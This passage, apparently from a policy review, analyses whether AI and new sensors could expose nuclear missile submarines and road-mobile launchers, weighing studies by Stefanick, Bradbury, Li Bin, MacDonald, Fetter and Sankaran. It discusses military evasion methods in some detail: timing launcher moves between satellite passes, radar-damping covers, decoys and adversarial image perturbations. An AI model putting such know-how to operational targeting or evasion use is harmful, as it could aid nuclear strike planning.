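Stefanick cites a Chinese source from the early 2000s that gave 120 decibels for China's Type 094 missile submarine. The figures of 90 and 110 are the low and high ends of the 1980s estimate for the American Ohio class that Snyder and Pelopidas cited when they asked for a calculation like this. The comparison is rough because the published figures may cover different frequency ranges.

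Real seas are also much less uniform than the formula assumes. Off Hainan Island, where China bases missile submarines, measured transmission loss changed by 20 to 30 decibels with small changes in direction. In the invented case, an extra 20 decibels of loss would cut the range from 10 kilometres to 1. In the Barents Sea, where Russian missile submarines patrol, background noise has recently risen by about 10 decibels a decade as shipping has increased. Temperature and salinity also affect how sound travels, and the simulations in *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) suggest that warming is shrinking detection ranges in most of the areas they cover.

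### What machine learning can add to sonar

Machine learning can raise the processing gain, or let operators lower the detection threshold without getting too many false alarms. A neural network trained on enough recordings may learn to tell a submarine's pump from a trawler's engine. Stefanick reports that the most successful systems combine such networks with ocean physics and older signal processing. Their performance still gets worse as the signal weakens relative to the noise, and nobody has published a thorough test of how well they work in different places and seasons.

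A gain of 3 decibels makes it possible to detect a signal half as strong as before. To cancel out 20 decibels of quieting, the software would have to recognise a signal one hundredth as strong. Adding hydrophones in a longer line also helps, but doubling the number adds about 3 decibels at best, and a small drone has no room for a long line.

Andrew Pfau's *A Roadmap to Successful Sonar AI* lists scarce training data among the main obstacles to sonar AI, along with preparing the data, keeping the software up to date and getting crews to trust it. A navy probably has the fewest recordings of an adversary's newest missile submarine, the one it most wants to recognise.

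AI can also combine data from many sensors. Breaking Defense reported in 2024 that algorithms already piece together acoustic clues from scores of scattered sensors. In the same article, the naval analyst Sidharth Kaushal argued that submarine hunters have enough good sensors but too much messy data for people to sort. RUSI's *Transparent Sea* (2024) summarises the article.

That is true only if the data can reach a computer that combines it. Each sensor can analyze its own recordings and send a short report of whether it detected a submarine, but this discards faint evidence. If the sensors send their raw recordings instead, software can find weaker signals, but the communication links have to carry far more data. A seabed cable near the coast can carry that much, but a drone meant to stay hidden in mid-ocean can't easily send it.

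Tracking software links separate detections into a path, but it can also link false alarms into a path that looks as plausible as a real one. Stefanick points out that above a certain density of false alarms, a tracker can lose its target even with unlimited computing power.

### How the Australian team reached 80%

The naval historian Norman Friedman concluded in a 2019 study published by the Australian National University's National Security College that missile submarines would probably become less vulnerable. *The Future of the Undersea Deterrent*, which the college published in 2020, contains differing conclusions.

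Bradbury and colleagues met in May 2019 for a two-day workshop that included specialists in marine science, nuclear physics and engineering. They defined a transparent ocean as one that sensors cover finely enough to detect large, unusual objects such as submarines. They imagined a dense network of satellites, aircraft, ships, drones and seabed sensors that would search for the sound of submarines, their magnetic, chemical and biological traces, and particles from their reactors.

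To estimate how likely this was, they used Intelfuze, a program built for intelligence analysts. It uses subjective logic, a form of probability that records both an estimate and how sure someone is of it. The team went through four steps:

- They split the question into ten issues, such as batteries, underwater communication and countermeasures. Each had two possible outcomes, which started at 50% each.
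- They judged how strongly progress on one issue would affect another. For example, if underwater communication became good enough, they thought it 75% likely that drones would be good enough for the mesh. They mostly gave 90% to fields that had advanced quickly for decades, such as computing, and 75% to slower ones, such as batteries.
- They took opinions on the issues from 16 papers and reports, and weighted each source by its reliability.
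- The program combined all of these into one probability and a separate measure of certainty.

They ran the model four times:

| Assumptions | Chance that the oceans become transparent | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| All issues included | 80% | 79% |
| No geographical advantage for the hunter | 71% | 70% |
| No progress in countermeasures | 88% | 77% |
| Neither | 83% | 65% |

The 80% is the chance that such a future arrives, not the share of submarines a navy would find in it.

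Progress in countermeasures lowers the chance only from 88% to 80%. During the Cold War, by contrast, Western navies made their submarines orders of magnitude harder to hear. Bradbury and colleagues think future submarines will have to hide from many kinds of sensor at once, so being quiet will no longer be enough. They conclude that the task of avoiding detection "may be insuperable".

This result depends heavily on the team's judgment that there would be a 75% chance of the oceans not being transparent if countermeasures became good enough for submarines to avoid detection. By the team's own definition, that chance should be close to 100%, because an ocean in which submarines avoid detection is not transparent. The model therefore understates the effect of successful countermeasures.

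The 16 sources also provide less evidence than their number suggests. The team drew 29 opinions from them, and eight came from a single 2015 report by Bryan Clark, a former American submariner. Of the 26 opinions about progress in detection, 23 had the same value, 90%. One source was a study that detected sharks from DNA in seawater, which has little bearing on submarines, though it may be very reliable about sharks. The team rated it 95% reliable and counted it as strong support for the idea that new sensors will detect the next generation of quiet submarines.

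The model also treats most advances as raising the odds, although a working mesh would need many of them together. If a mesh needed five advances, each with an independent 90% chance of being achieved, it would have only a 59% chance of working.

Bradbury and colleagues acknowledge that their inputs are judgments, and they prefer words such as "likely" to exact percentages. They published every judgment, which makes their study easier to check than the RAND and Livermore workshops. But the 80% figure is best read as a summary of what the team believed in 2019, because it isn't based on any measurements of submarines.

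### Sanchez's verdict on each technology

Sanchez, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examined quantum sensors, sensors in space, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that only AI applied to passive sonar can improve detection, and that the improvement is "evolutionary rather than revolutionary". Stefanick's figures partly explain why the other technologies offer so little.

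Quantum sensors could measure magnetic fields very precisely. A submarine's steel hull slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and existing instruments can detect this from about 1 kilometre away. The distortion weakens with the cube of the distance, so a quantum instrument working from 6 kilometres, as some people claim is possible, would have to detect a signal 216 times weaker. CSIS's *Quantum Sensing and the Future of Warfare* warns that such sensitive sensors also pick up vibration, temperature changes and electromagnetic clutter. A decoy could fool one by imitating only a very weak signal. 9DASHLINE's *Quantum sensors and submarine invulnerability* likewise predicts that these sensors will not expose submarines enough to threaten deterrence.

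Detecting submarines by their gravity is even less promising. A submerged submarine weighs the same as the water it displaces, so it hardly changes the gravity around it. Measurements from ships and aircraft blur together everything within 1 to 10 kilometres, and even with a more precise instrument, operators would still have to distinguish a submarine from a large sand wave on the seabed.

Satellite radar can search for the surface disturbance from a submarine's wake. But in Chinese simulations quoted by Stefanick, the chance of detection dropped sharply when the submarine was slow or deep, or the wind was strong. Missile submarines on patrol can stay slow and deep for weeks.

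Satellites could also search for submarines by shining lasers into the sea. Bradbury and colleagues cite a news report that a Chinese programme is meant to find submarines 500 metres down with such a laser. A satellite in low orbit moves at about 7 kilometres a second, so Stefanick estimates that its laser would need to fire about 2,000 pulses a second to hit a hull 10 metres wide three times as it passed. That would take a laser of about 2 kilowatts, compared with about 10 kilowatts for the least powerful laser weapons.

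Even then, if each pulse lit a spot 10 metres wide, one satellite would need more than four years to scan 10 million square kilometres once. Clouds also block the laser, and they cover 50 to 80% of the sky over the Taiwan Strait.

The main acoustic alternative to listening is active sonar. A navy can place the transmitter and receivers far apart, so that a submarine's crew can hear the pulse but can't locate the receivers. The pulse still reveals that someone is searching, which matters little to a navy guarding its own waters but a great deal to an attack submarine hiding in another country's.

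### Whose submarines, who is hunting and where

Cote (2019) argued in *Invisible nuclear-armed submarines, or transparent oceans?* that whether submarines are getting harder to hide depends on whose submarines they are, who is hunting them and where. Stefanick's comparison of three navies supports this, but the two works are not fully independent because Cote commented on a draft of Stefanick's. The Australian team, however, expected geography to matter less by the 2050s.

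American missile submarines can sail straight into the open Atlantic and Pacific, where they have tens of millions of square kilometres to hide in. Other ships need to do little to protect them, because an enemy would struggle even to begin a search.

Russian and Chinese submarines leave port close to American allies and have been easier to hear. They mostly stay in protected waters near home, which navies call bastions. Russia uses the Barents and Kara Seas and the Sea of Okhotsk. China probably uses the South China Sea, the Yellow Sea and parts of the East China Sea. Aircraft, surface ships, mines and attack submarines there can threaten anyone who comes looking for them.

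Russian and Chinese submarines are becoming quieter, but the evidence is patchy. An American general said in 2021 that Russia's newest cruise missile submarine was nearly as quiet as American submarines, and US naval intelligence had assessed in 2009 that Russia's Borei missile submarines were only slightly noisier than that cruise missile submarine. American and Chinese sources disagree about how loud China's older submarines are. A retired American intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that they were too quiet for the US Navy to be sure of finding them once a crisis began.

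A Chinese submarine leaving the East China Sea for the open Pacific might pass through the Miyako Strait, which is about 250 kilometres wide. In 2021, Chinese naval researchers estimated how far away American passive sonar could detect submarines there. Passive sonar can be broadband, which detects noise across many frequencies, or narrowband, which picks out the steady tones that machinery makes.

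| American sonar | Slow submarine | Fast submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Towed behind a ship, broadband | 1–3 km | 3–46 km |
| Towed behind a ship, narrowband | 1–6 km | 4–49 km |
| Large seabed array, broadband | 5–52 km | 50–89 km |
| Large seabed array, narrowband | 30–63 km | 52–90 km |

Two seabed arrays would cover the strait if each could detect a submarine 63 kilometres away, but it would take 25 if the range were only 5 kilometres. A rich country could afford even 25, so a strait remains a good place to detect submarines. But an enemy can jam the arrays or cut their cables. In 2021 Norway found that someone or something had cut the cables of one of its undersea surveillance networks.

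Searching a whole bastion is much harder. Stefanick assumes that Russia's bastions and China's each cover about 3 million square kilometres. He supposes that the United States sends ten attack submarines to search one of these areas for five missile submarines. Each attack submarine detects everything within 10 kilometres, raises no false alarms and moves at 10 kilometres an hour, so it searches 200 square kilometres an hour. All ten would cover the area in 63 days.

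That would be enough if the missile submarines stayed still. A moving submarine can enter water that the hunters have already searched, so the chance of finding it after t days is about 1 − e^(−t/63). That chance reaches 95% after about 180 days. The chance of finding all five is 77% after 180 days and about 10% after 60.

These assumptions favour the hunters, who know which part of the bastion each missile submarine is in and face no attacks themselves. Twenty attack submarines, ten for each country, would be 40% of the 50 that the US Navy had in 2022, and the navy would badly need them elsewhere in a war over Taiwan.

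By the same arithmetic, better software that extended the detection range from 10 to 14 kilometres would shorten the search from 180 days to about 130. Cutting it to 18 days would take a range of 100 kilometres, which in the simple formula requires a gain of 20 decibels. The American fleet's patrol area is at least ten times as large, so at the original 10-kilometre range the search would take about five years, even if American submarines were as easy to hear as the ones in the example.

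A hunter can avoid having to search for a submarine by following it from the moment it leaves port, as the US Navy did in the Cold War. Stefanick thinks this is the most plausible way to threaten a fleet. But the hunter has to start in peacetime, follow the submarine for months and wait outside the ports, which are the easiest places for the defender to watch.

### Underwater drones as hunters and guards

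Those who expect submarines to lose their ability to hide mostly base their argument on large numbers of drones. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* describes thousands of hard-to-detect vessels spreading through the oceans. David Stupples of City St George's, University of London, wrote in 2025 that by the 2030s AI and networks of uncrewed vessels might make the sea as transparent to sensors as radar made the sky.

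Drones have trouble keeping up with a submarine. Chinese researchers calculated that a large American drone with an improved power system could travel 560 kilometres at 19 kilometres an hour, or about 2,780 kilometres in 12 days at half that speed. A missile submarine's patrol lasts for months. A small reactor would solve the energy problem, but such a drone would need the same quietening as a modern submarine and might cost nearly as much.

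Several drones could take turns tracking a submarine, each signalling the next when its battery ran low. Nobody can predict where the submarine will be then, so a replacement has to be within signalling range wherever that happens. Stefanick assumes a range of 10 kilometres, which he considers generous because the submarine might hear the signal. Spacing drones 10 kilometres apart across 10 million square kilometres would take about 100,000 of them, plus many more in transit or under repair.

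The result depends almost entirely on the distance between drones. If they are 50 kilometres apart, the number needed falls to 4,000, which a large navy might conceivably afford. A breakthrough in quiet long-distance underwater communication would therefore weaken Stefanick's argument more than cheaper drones would.

Drones that only listened for submarines, without following them, would not need to call a replacement. But in the hypothetical sonar case, covering the same 10 million square kilometres would take at least 32,000 drones to detect the 120-decibel submarine and more than 3 million to detect one 20 decibels quieter. Making submarines quieter is probably easier than building a hundred times as many drones.

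Drones are much more practical for guarding a bastion. They can recharge nearby, report by cable and use active sonar, because they don't have to hide. There is also more data there for training AI, since fixed sensors record the same waters for years and the navy knows where its own ships were.

These sensors may detect a hunter crossing a bastion. Suppose the hunter would take 60 days on average to find a missile submarine, and the defender's sensors would take 20 days on average to find the hunter. If both search at random, the defender has a 75% chance of finding the hunter before it finds the submarine. Doubling the number of sensors raises that chance to about 86%.

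Anything trailing a missile submarine is still at risk, because the submarine can deliberately lead it within range of its own side's sensors. Cold War analysts called this "delousing".

The Russian design bureau Rubin advertises a drone, the Surrogat, that can travel about 1,400 kilometres while imitating a submarine and laying a false trail. Outsiders can't confirm whether it is in service. In 2017 Chinese state media revealed a plan to spend about $300 million on an undersea surveillance network in the South and East China Seas. Defense One reports that China plans to extend its automated tracking of submarines across several seas and oceans, using five layers of sensors.

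Clark, whose 2015 report was the source of many of the Australian team's opinions, later wrote *Fighting into the Bastions* (2023) with Timothy Walton for the Hudson Institute. It warns that new sensors and weapons are making it harder for American attack submarines to reach their targets. Better submarine detection in the waters near Russia and China could therefore make those countries' missile submarines safer from the United States.

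### Why the forecasts differ

Different time horizons explain only a little of the disagreement. Stupples expects the change in the 2030s, a period the other three also cover. Bradbury and colleagues were writing about the 2050s, and Sanchez looks ahead several decades. Stefanick's 20-year forecast ends in 2045, though he expects American submarines to stay safe for longer.

The number of sensors matters more. Bradbury and colleagues assume a dense mesh without estimating how many sensors it would need, what they would cost or how far each could detect a submarine. Stefanick gives detection ranges and calculates how many drones a relay would need, which for the open ocean is an enormous number. Those who expect such a mesh would have to show how a sensor could detect a slow, deep submarine from much further away, or how a navy could keep a huge number of short-range sensors working.

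The two sides also disagree about countermeasures. The Australian team treats them as one issue among ten, while Stefanick expects the defender to jam, deceive and attack at every stage, from the first detection through the months of tracking that follow. He also sets a higher bar for the attacker, who must know where nearly all the submarines are at the same moment to carry out a disarming strike. An ocean could be transparent in the Australian team's sense if sensors often detected submarines briefly.

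Stefanick and Sanchez have the stronger case for the next 20 years, because their conclusions rest on known physical limits and, in Stefanick's paper, on numbers that others can check. Neither can rule out a secret advance. The Pentagon reviewed Stefanick's paper before publication, and the Soviet Union took years to learn that the US Navy was following its submarines. The uncertainty is much greater for the 2050s. Bradbury and colleagues are right that nobody can predict science in detail that far ahead, but unexpected advances could help submarines hide as well as help navies find them.

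The Strategist, an Australian commentary site, argues that submarines will not suddenly become easy to find, but that better sensing and signal processing could seriously weaken their ability to hide. Finabel (2026), a European military research centre, still describes missile submarines in the open ocean as nearly invulnerable, though it relies on Friedman's earlier work for this claim.

Stefanick's calculations do not cover Britain or France. Britain's submarines have the great advantage of using the open Atlantic, but an enemy that managed to follow the one on patrol from its base in Scotland would usually have found every British nuclear weapon at sea. Participants at a conference co-organised by British Pugwash (2016) broadly agreed that new technology posed no immediate threat to the British fleet, but many wanted the government to stop assuming the fleet was invulnerable and to speak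 of "potential vulnerability".

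## Studies of whether mobile missile launchers can still hide

Radar satellites can detect a truck at night and through cloud, so most quantitative studies of the search for mobile launchers focus on whether these satellites could track them. Li Bin in 2007, Thomas MacDonald in 2021 and 2023, and Steve Fetter and Jaganath Sankaran in 2024 all concluded that launchers can still escape if their owners take sensible precautions. How much this reassures a state depends on how many launchers it has and how many are out of their garrisons when the attack comes.

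### Li Bin on twenty Chinese launchers

In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (2007), Li Bin of Tsinghua University in Beijing examined the DF-31, a road-mobile intercontinental missile that China was developing. Published figures for it contradicted each other, so Li worked out the vehicle's size from photographs, assuming it had the standard width of a Chinese lorry. Li estimated that it was 18 metres long and weighed about 56 tonnes with its missile, close to the limit for ordinary Chinese roads. Li suspected that China had accepted a smaller warhead and a shorter range to keep the vehicle within that limit.

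Li assumed a force of 20 launchers and no system to warn of an attack. If the United States knew where all 20 were when it fired, moving would not save them. A missile from a submarine 4,000 kilometres away takes 14 minutes to arrive. By then, a launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour could be on any road within about 9 kilometres, and Li calculated that 8 to 16 warheads would cover those roads. Even at 90 kilometres an hour, which such a vehicle could hardly manage, his highest estimate was 80 warheads per launcher, or 1,600 in all, slightly fewer than the 1,632 warheads of that type that American submarines then carried.

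That result is now dated. Attacking China's present 132 mobile intercontinental launchers with 8 to 16 warheads each would take about 1,060 to 2,110 warheads, and the United States has deployed about 1,770.

Li was more confident that launchers could hide. A Chinese news report had described an exercise in which launchers went out on patrol only after a nuclear attack and received their warheads on the fifth day. Li thought this was too late, since the attack might already have destroyed the launchers. He suggested moving a few at a time to new hiding sites in peacetime, in cloudy weather and without warheads. They would not have to move often, because Li believed Chinese strategy aimed to make nuclear threats against China unconvincing, which required only showing that the United States could lose track of the missiles.

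### What a radar satellite misses

Li tested this idea against a constellation of 21 radar satellites that the United States planned but never deployed. They would have orbited about 1,000 kilometres up and used a radar mode that detects only moving objects. The echo from a vehicle driving towards the satellite has a slightly higher frequency than the echo from the ground around it, and the echo from one driving away has a slightly lower frequency. Each satellite could have watched a given spot for about 13 minutes before the next one took over.

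Buildings, hills and trees block the radar's view when the satellite is low in the sky. Li estimated that the radar would have less than a one-in-four chance of seeing a launcher beside a row of three-storey buildings, provided the crew knew roughly where the satellite was and kept to the sheltered side. He measured that chance by the angle of open sky. It is smaller when measured by time, about two minutes of a 13-minute pass directly overhead, because the satellite crosses the highest part of the sky fastest. The radar would have almost no chance of seeing a launcher on a road with trees along both sides.

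A launcher driving at right angles to the radar beam disappears from the radar because its distance from the radar is not changing. This happens at almost every bend. At 20 kilometres an hour, the launcher would disappear for 36 to 100 seconds and travel 200 to 560 metres in that time. The radar could find it again on an empty road, but at a busy junction it could not distinguish the launcher from other vehicles.

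Li also considered covering the launcher with a flat-sided box that reflects most of the radar beam away from the satellite. The weaker echo shortens the distance at which the radar can detect the launcher. The satellite is 1,000 kilometres above the ground, so as this detection range falls towards that figure, the area the radar can search shrinks to a small patch.

| Launcher's radar echo, in square metres | Detection range | Satellites needed |
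|---|---|---|
| 10 (no cover) | 2,800 km | 21 |
| 2 | 1,970 km | 50 |
| 0.2 | 1,310 km | 200 |
| 0.01 (theoretical limit) | 1,033 km | 2,139 |

The theoretical limit cannot be reached in practice, partly because the front of the cab is hard to shield. But even a fairly crude cover that cut the radar echo to 2 square metres would more than double the number of satellites needed.

Li's calculations deal almost entirely with radar. He accepted that spies, intercepted messages or ordinary satellite photographs might reveal a missile's position during maintenance, and he proposed moving the missiles regularly to counter this. His plan stores the warheads separately, and they would also have to survive, but he did not calculate how safe they would be.

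### How a sighting goes stale

In his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Hide and Seek* (2021), Thomas MacDonald simulated how often different satellite constellations would detect mobile launchers and estimated how uncertain an attacker would be about their positions. He then worked out how the attacker would use explosions to cover the area where the launchers might be, modelling one opponent on a par with the attacker and one weaker.

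The Stanton Foundation's *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example*, an unsigned plan for research on the same problem, describes the hunter's uncertainty as a probability distribution over the places the launcher could be. A sighting shrinks the likely area to a point, and the area then spreads along every road the launcher could have taken. A satellite pass that finds nothing still rules out the roads that were in view.

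A hypothetical case shows how fast the area can grow. Suppose satellites pass every 24 minutes, the best interval in Lieber and Press's North Korean model, and the crew drives at 40 kilometres an hour between passes and takes cover before each one. The roads are as dense as the Chinese average Li used, and each warhead covers 5.75 kilometres of road, also Li's figure.

| Time since the last sighting | Distance the launcher could have gone | Roads within that distance | Warheads to cover them |
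|---|---|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 16 km | 137 km | 24 |
| 48 minutes | 32 km | 547 km | 95 |
| 2 hours | 80 km | 3,418 km | about 590 |

The distances overstate how far a launcher could travel, because roads bend and a crew needs time to get in and out of cover. Even if they were halved, an attacker would still need about 150 warheads for a single launcher after two hours.

In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, MacDonald (2023) argued that earlier scholarship had implicitly assumed that states would operate their launchers badly. Satellite orbits are predictable, so a crew can know when the next pass is due. Calculations of how much of a road network satellites can see, and how often, are accurate for a crew that ignores these passes, but a crew that moves only between them can avoid being found for as long as it can hide during them. MacDonald, by then at the Carnegie Endowment, concluded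 that simple changes in how crews operate would protect mobile missiles today. He thought technical countermeasures, some already in service, could protect them into the near future.

Real crews might struggle to do this, because they have to take on fuel, change shifts and stay in touch with headquarters, and some of that cannot wait for a gap. Soviet crews sent position reports that American analysts could sometimes decode. If Bracken is right that no country has ever sent out its whole mobile force, no government has tried this on the scale that a nuclear crisis would demand. MacDonald gives good reasons to think that launchers can hide, but how well they would hide depends on training and discipline that outsiders cannot see.

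Some launchers will be under cover when an attacker decides to strike. According to the Stanton proposal, the attacker would therefore probably have to track the entire force for days or even weeks beforehand, in all weather.

### How many satellites, and at what cost

MacDonald found that tracking launchers would take 50 or more radar satellites, depending on the conditions, and cost a few hundred billion dollars. Fetter and Sankaran cite a 2007 study by the US Congressional Budget Office that is broadly consistent with this. The most capable system in that study had 21 satellites and cost $66 billion to $95 billion to build and run for 20 years. At the same cost per satellite, 50 would cost roughly $160 billion to $230 billion. Even on the most optimistic assumptions, the 21 satellites could have watched fairly fast-moving vehicles only 40 to 67% of the time.

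Radar satellites have become far cheaper since then. The Finnish company ICEYE has launched 18 that each weigh 85 kilograms and cost $5 million to $10 million. Fetter and Sankaran think hundreds or thousands of such satellites could persistently monitor the Earth's surface.

The saving is smaller than those prices suggest. On each orbit, a small satellite can image only about a hundredth of the area that one of the Budget Office's large satellites would have covered. Matching one large satellite would therefore take about 100 small ones, which would cost $500 million to $1 billion in total, compared with an estimated $1 billion or so for adding a large one. But 100 satellites in different orbits leave shorter gaps in coverage than one does, an enemy would find it harder to destroy them all, and prices may continue to fall. The cost of satellites alone may not protect launchers for much longer,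 so the argument that launchers can hide depends increasingly on countermeasures.

Photographic satellites are also multiplying, but they need daylight and a fairly clear sky, which together occur in about 30% of hours over land. Fetter and Sankaran checked a year of weather records for two American submarine bases and two bomber bases. Satellite cameras could have seen all four at once for only 64 hours that year.

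The rest of the time, a hunter has to rely mainly on radar. On a cloudy night, according to the Stanton proposal, radar is the only sensor that can watch a wide area, so a defender who jams it or fools it with decoys can break the tracking altogether. For satellites, this is a good answer to Lieber and Press's argument that a defender must counter every sensor at once. It is less convincing for the informers, ground sensors and intercepted radio traffic that Bracken expects a hunter to combine with satellites, since those also work in the dark.

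Interfering with satellites could itself make a crisis worse. Fetter and Sankaran give the example of China attacking American warning satellites only to weaken missile defences in the region, which leaders in Washington might mistake for an attempt to blind them before a nuclear strike.

### Telling a launcher from a lorry

The satellites' images are useful only if software can recognise a launcher in them. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that a program that wrongly flags 0.01% of other vehicles as launchers could produce about 100 false targets for every real one. This implies that the search area contains about a million other vehicles per launcher.

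They also describe a US Air Force test of target recognition software that had been trained on views of a single missile from an angle. When tested on several missiles seen from almost directly above, the software was right about 25% of the time but estimated its success rate at 90%, so a commander relying on that estimate would not have known how poor the targeting was.

A defender can also cause such errors deliberately. Small changes to an image that people would not notice can make recognition software misclassify it, and changes designed for one program often work on others. A state cannot test such changes on an adversary's secret software, but the research that Fetter and Sankaran review suggests that it can build a substitute program and test them on that. In 2020 researchers defeated 13 recently proposed defences against such changes. But nobody has found a change that works against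 every program, and much of the research used digital images, which are easier to alter precisely than a truck's appearance from orbit.

This part of Fetter and Sankaran's case is the most likely to become outdated. Their examples of software failing come from 2021 or earlier, and they cite a 2020 warning that the growing demand for computing power would make further progress in deep learning unsustainable. The software has improved greatly since then.

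The success of a physical disguise depends less on how good the software is. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile intercontinental missile whose vehicle looked like an ordinary articulated lorry. The vehicle weighed about as much as a loaded lorry, and hundreds of thousands of similar lorries used Soviet roads. Fetter and Sankaran think that no one could have told them apart even in the sharpest satellite image. Software might still detect a lorry with an unusual pattern of movement, such as repeated returns to a missile base, so the driver would also have to imitate ordinary traffic.

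Radio signals are easier to fake. Fetter and Sankaran suggest that a state could cheaply deploy hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real one and use generative AI to make the decoys' traffic convincing.

An attacker that recognised the right vehicle would still have to hit it. Like RAND's researchers, Fetter and Sankaran find that this could take several warheads if the launcher is on a single road, and several dozen if it has a choice of roads. The United States has never equipped its nuclear missiles to receive new target positions in flight, because an enemy might interfere with the signal or even divert the warhead.

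### How the same technology protects launchers

Cheap satellites can also make a nuclear force harder to disable. States now depend on a small number of large satellites to warn of an attack and carry orders to dispersed forces. Fetter and Sankaran expect constellations in low orbit to be much more resilient. In a constellation of 30,000 satellites like SpaceX's Starlink, about two dozen would be high above the horizon anywhere on Earth, and one rocket could launch replacements for 60 that an enemy had destroyed.

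Navigation is especially important for mobile missiles because guiding them requires knowing where they were launched from. One company plans more than 300 small navigation satellites with a signal 1,000 times stronger than GPS, which would be much harder to jam. Launcher crews could then find their position despite enemy jamming.

More frequent images could also calm an arms race, because rivals that can count each other's forces reliably have less reason to assume the worst. But Fetter and Sankaran are unsure whether governments would trust camouflage and deception enough to do without a larger arsenal. The benefits are also uneven, since the United States and China can build large satellite constellations but North Korea and Pakistan cannot.

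### The odds of destroying every launcher

Tracking one launcher is much easier than disarming a country. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), a paper on autonomous systems and nuclear weapons, identifies the main hurdle as finding and tracking all of a country's mobile missiles, reliably and in time. The following illustrative figures assume that the attacker has the same chance of finding and destroying each launcher, and that the outcome for one launcher does not affect the others.

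| Launchers | Average number that survive, at 95% | Chance that none survives, at 95% | Chance that none survives, at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 1 | 36% | 82% |
| 100 | 5 | 0.6% | 37% |
| 198, as in Russia | 10 | 0.004% | 14% |

If an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, independently of the others, five survive on average and the chance of destroying them all is about 0.6% (0.95¹⁰⁰). At 99%, one survives on average and the chance of destroying them all is about 37%.

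Even with perfect tracking, a 99% chance of destroying a launcher is hard to reach. If a fifth of missiles malfunction, as Lieber and Press assume in one calculation, a single weapon aimed at the right place works 80% of the time. Two weapons raise the chance of success to 96%, and three raise it above 99%.

A small arsenal is more vulnerable. If an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each launcher, a state with ten launchers has a 60% chance of losing them all. Ten more would cut that chance to 36%, which gives the state a strong reason to build them.

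This need for near-perfect success applies only to attacks on nuclear forces. Wermeling (2026), in *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific*, writes that new American mobile launchers may not survive against Chinese forces. Those launchers are conventional, and China would gain a great deal by destroying 70% of them. But an attacker that destroyed 70% of Russia's mobile intercontinental nuclear launchers would still face about 60 of them.

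The assumption that failures are independent matters as much as the percentages. Suppose instead that the tracking system misses all 100 launchers one time in twenty and otherwise finds them all. The attacker still has a 95% chance of destroying any given launcher, and five still survive on average. But the attacker now destroys the whole force 95% of the time and faces all 100 launchers the other 5%.

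Real failures would probably fall between these extremes. If launchers hid in groups of ten and the attacker found or missed each group as a whole, it would have a 60% chance of destroying the entire force. The 0.6% figure therefore offers little reassurance to a defender whose launchers all rely on the same kind of cover.

Shared failures help the attacker only if it can detect them in advance. It will know if cloud or jamming has blinded its satellites, and it can delay the attack. It may not know that a new disguise has fooled its software, especially if the software is as overconfident as the Air Force's program was. It could then attack believing it had found every launcher, and face retaliation from nearly the whole force.

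### In garrison and on the road

In peacetime, many launchers sit in garrisons whose positions an attacker can learn in advance. Hiding between satellite passes protects only the launchers that have already left their garrisons.

Suppose a state has 100 launchers, with 90 in garrison and 10 hidden in the countryside. A surprise attack destroys all 90 in garrison and has a 95% chance of destroying each hidden one. The chance that none survives is 60%. If all 100 had dispersed beforehand, it would be 0.6%. Two analysts who agree about the sensors could therefore reach opposite conclusions if one assumes a surprise attack in peacetime and the other assumes a crisis in which the launchers have already dispersed.

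A government has little reason to launch a nuclear attack without a crisis, so the second assumption is usually more realistic. But the launchers have to disperse first, and Fetter and Sankaran warn that satellites can be dangerous even without tracking them continuously. If satellites show crews preparing to leave, the other side may see a last chance to strike.

A few minutes can decide whether a launcher survives. Suppose the defender needs 10 minutes to detect an attack and get its launchers moving. If the attacking missile takes 20 minutes to arrive, a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour gets almost 7 kilometres away, more than twice the distance at which Li expected a 100-kiloton warhead to destroy it. If the missile takes 14 minutes, as in Li's submarine attack scenario, the launcher gets less than 3 kilometres away and probably does not survive. Without a warning system, which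 Li assumed China lacked, the launcher would not move before the missile arrived.

Sending the launchers out early avoids this race, but an opponent may take it as preparation for war. Li advised against starting patrols in a crisis partly for that reason, and preferred to have some missiles already hidden. He also worried that if the United States claimed it could follow China's mobile missiles everywhere, and China believed it, China might put nuclear warheads on them in peacetime, giving up the safety and security of storing the warheads separately.

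## Studies that expect AI to help the defender

Software that searches for missile launchers can also help to hide them. Edward Geist's *Deterrence under uncertainty* (2023) argues that AI could greatly change nuclear deterrence even if it never exposes the forces that states rely on to retaliate. Geist had written up RAND's 2017 workshops, where one group of participants expected states to protect their launchers with AI-made fakes, and his book develops that idea. It argues that AI makes deception easier and more effective, and so may add to the fog of war that military planners hoped it would reduce.

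### Why more data may not help

Fetter and Sankaran concluded in 2024 that mobile launchers can still escape. In October 1996 the chief of staff of the US Air Force had predicted that it would become possible to find and target anything that moved on the Earth's surface in the first quarter of the 21st century, which is now over. Herbert Lin of Stanford University repeats the prediction in his review of Geist's book.

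Lin (2025) explains in *More Data Is Not the Answer* that Geist gives two reasons why such predictions keep failing. One is that the data may be wrong. An informer may work for the enemy, or a sensor may be faulty. To decide which reports to ignore, analysts need a theory of who might be deceiving them and how. They cannot get that theory from more reports, because those may also be false. If ten informers place a launcher in the same valley and the enemy controls all ten, an analyst who counts reports grows more confident with each one.

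The other reason is the amount of computing required. If a satellite photographs 20 similar trucks on each of two passes, there are about 2.4 billion billion ways to match the trucks in the first picture with those in the second. A standard method finds the best match between two pictures quickly, but no known method is fast in every case for three or more.

Lin points out that this result concerns the worst case. Ordinary cases may be much easier, because the software can discard impossible matches, such as one that would require a truck to travel 100 kilometres in ten minutes. Approximate answers also tend to need far less computing, but they are less useful for a disarming strike, which has to destroy nearly every launcher. The argument from unreliable data is the stronger of the two, because faster computers do not stop informers from giving false information.

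### How to fool a recogniser

An image-recognition system scores each object in an image by how closely it resembles a launcher, and flags those that score above a threshold. It learns to score objects from labelled examples. A defender can therefore interfere with the objects, the image or the examples.

Suppose a state sets out 300 decoys among its 100 launchers. At one threshold, the attacker's software detects 90 of the launchers but also mistakes 90 decoys for launchers, so half the attacker's weapons hit decoys. A stricter threshold cuts the number of mistaken decoys to 30, but it also cuts the number of detected launchers to 70, so 30 launchers survive instead of 10.

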